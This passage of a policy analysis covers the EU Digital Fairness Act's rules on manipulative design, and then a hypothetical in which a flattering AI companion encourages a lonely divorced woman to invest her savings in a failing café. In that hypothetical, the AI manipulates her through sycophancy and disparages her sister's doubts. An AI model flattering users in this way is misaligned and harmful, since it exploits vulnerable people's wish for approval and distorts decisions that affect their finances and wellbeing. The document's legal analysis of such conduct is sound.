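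The Commission has kept the general test and widened the exception for vulnerable people. The 2005 directive's exception covers infirmity, age and credulity. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that the new text also covers a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. How many people this would help depends on how judges interpret "gravity". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, financial pressure or loneliness can change how someone responds to commercial pressure, and many people in those states would not seem gravely impaired to a court.

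### Designs it would ban

The larger change is a set of rules that don't use the consumer test. Breaking one would be unfair by definition, so nobody would need to show what an average consumer would have done. The table combines the accounts of Domínguez de Olazábal, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog and Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*. A loot box is a random prize in a video game.

| Practice | What the proposal would do | Does the protection depend on the user noticing? |
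|---|---|---|
| False low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons, fake notifications, nagging pop-ups | Ban them in all circumstances | No |
| Other interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate people | Ban them, once an authority shows that likelihood | Perhaps, depending on what counts as manipulation |
| Paid loot boxes | Ban them for minors; make companies disclose the odds and let players turn the boxes off | For adults, yes |
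| Autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions | Make companies provide an off switch | Yes |
| Paid posts by influencers | Require the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" | Yes |

The ten designs on the new blacklist include both kinds of influence that philosophers argue about. A false low-stock claim works only on people who believe it, whereas a pop-up that keeps asking someone to change her mind is obvious and works by annoying people until they give in. The proposal would ban both, regardless of the kind of influence. The Commission could also add designs to the list without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power but think it should cover the whole list of banned practices, not just the digital ones.

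The proposed general ban on manipulative interfaces resembles an existing rule for online platforms, but would apply to every trader with an online interface. The outcome of a case could depend on how the court defines manipulation. If the court adopted the view that manipulation must be hidden, a company could defend a design by explaining it on the screen. But the proposal also covers interfaces that are likely to distort people's economic behavior in other ways, so an authority might still win against a design that the company had explained.

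The Commission chose a much weaker remedy for addictive features. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" appears in the operative provisions of EU legislation for the first time in this proposal and in one on protecting children online. Yet adults would get only the option to turn these features off. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn them off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

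Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights group EDRi, argues that this leaves people to protect themselves, and compares it to cookie consent banners. Research on defaults supports this criticism, since people who understand why a company switched on endless scrolling may still leave it on. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies could cite the off switch as a defense against the general ban on manipulation.

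Other critics think the proposal does too much. CCIA, a technology industry group, complained in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that it duplicates existing rules. The consumer organization BEUC, in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, backed clear red lines against designs that make people spend more time and money without noticing. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of researchers' comments, see the proposal as an important response to changing markets if authorities enforce it consistently. Fines under the proposal could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

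### A companion that admits it flatters

Suppose a recently divorced woman pays €15 a month for an AI companion and talks to it most evenings. A banner above every conversation states that the companion is an AI and may agree with her even when she is wrong. She tells it she wants to quit her job and put her €40,000 savings into a friend's café. The companion praises her courage and suggests that her sister, who has doubts, is afraid of change. She invests the money, and the café closes within a year.

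Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator would have to start with the technique. The woman read every reply, so nothing was subliminal. The company would deny deceiving her and point to the banner. It could add that the Commission accepts warnings about hallucinations, and that flattery is just another known flaw. But unlike hallucinations, flattery can make a company money by bringing users back. The regulator would have a better case for calling the technique manipulative, since it exploits a lonely person's wish for approval. The strongest evidence would be internal, such as proof that the company had tested a more candid version and dropped it because people spent less time talking to it. It would then be hard to describe the flattery as incidental.

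The banner would help the company most in arguing that the woman could make an informed decision. She knew that the companion might agree with her when she was wrong, and nothing prevented her from asking an accountant about the café. The regulator could answer that such banners had little effect in Ibrahim's experiment. But that experiment concerned quarrels rather than investments, and its average results don't show how the banner affected this woman.

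Recital 29 would let the regulator argue that the woman knew about the flattery but couldn't resist it. Experiments show that warned people did not resist, but not whether they were unable to or saw no reason to. Engel's mock jurors raised the same difficulty. A court that took "not able" literally might require something close to compulsion, and very few users would meet that standard.

It would be even harder to prove that she would have decided differently. The regulator could compare many similar users, and might find that 20 out of 1,000 make an investment like hers after talking to a neutral companion and 30 out of 1,000 after talking to a flattering one. If flattery never puts anyone off investing, it accounts for 10 of those 30 investments, so the chance that it accounts for hers is about one in three. Flattery would have to more than double the number of people who invest before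 it was more likely than not to account for her investment.

The article also covers groups, which could help the regulator. In this example, flattery causes one extra risky investment for every 100 users, or 10,000 among a million. A court would have to decide whether that makes significant harm "reasonably likely". Losing €40,000 and a job should count as significant financial harm, but the company would blame the friend's enthusiasm for the decision and the café's failure for the loss.

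Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, would probably not help the woman, because it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. She might fit the last category if the divorce had left her poor, but loneliness alone is not on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a regulator can still use Article 5(1)(a) when a system exploits other vulnerabilities.

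In consumer law, the 2005 directive would mainly concern her subscription, because the company didn't sell her the café. A reasonably observant consumer would have read the banner, and a judge might conclude that such a person could decide for herself whether the companion was worth €15 a month. The company's position would be weaker if the judge treated her as vulnerable. She had described her divorce to the companion at length, so the company could hardly argue that it couldn't have known.

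The Digital Fairness Act would widen that case slightly. It would treat continued use of a service as a commercial decision, so an authority could consider the hours she spent talking to the companion as well as the money she paid. If the flattery counted as an AI interaction that encourages compulsive use, the company would have to let her turn it off. That would help only if she chose to do so, and Cheng's participants preferred the approving replies.

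Under all of these tests, the company holds most of the evidence, including the conversations, the instructions and the results of its own trials. An investigator could replay the woman's messages to a less flattering version of the model and compare the replies. But the company may have replaced the model by then, and the same model can answer the same message differently each time. Different replies would also have led her to write different messages, so only the first few exchanges could be compared directly.

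The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that proving manipulation in court takes years, while harm continues and new manipulative features appear. It mentions a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after months of intensive interaction with an AI companion. The harm in such a case is clearly significant, but a regulator relying on Article 5(1)(a) would still have to connect the harm to a technique in the system and show what the boy would have done without that technique.
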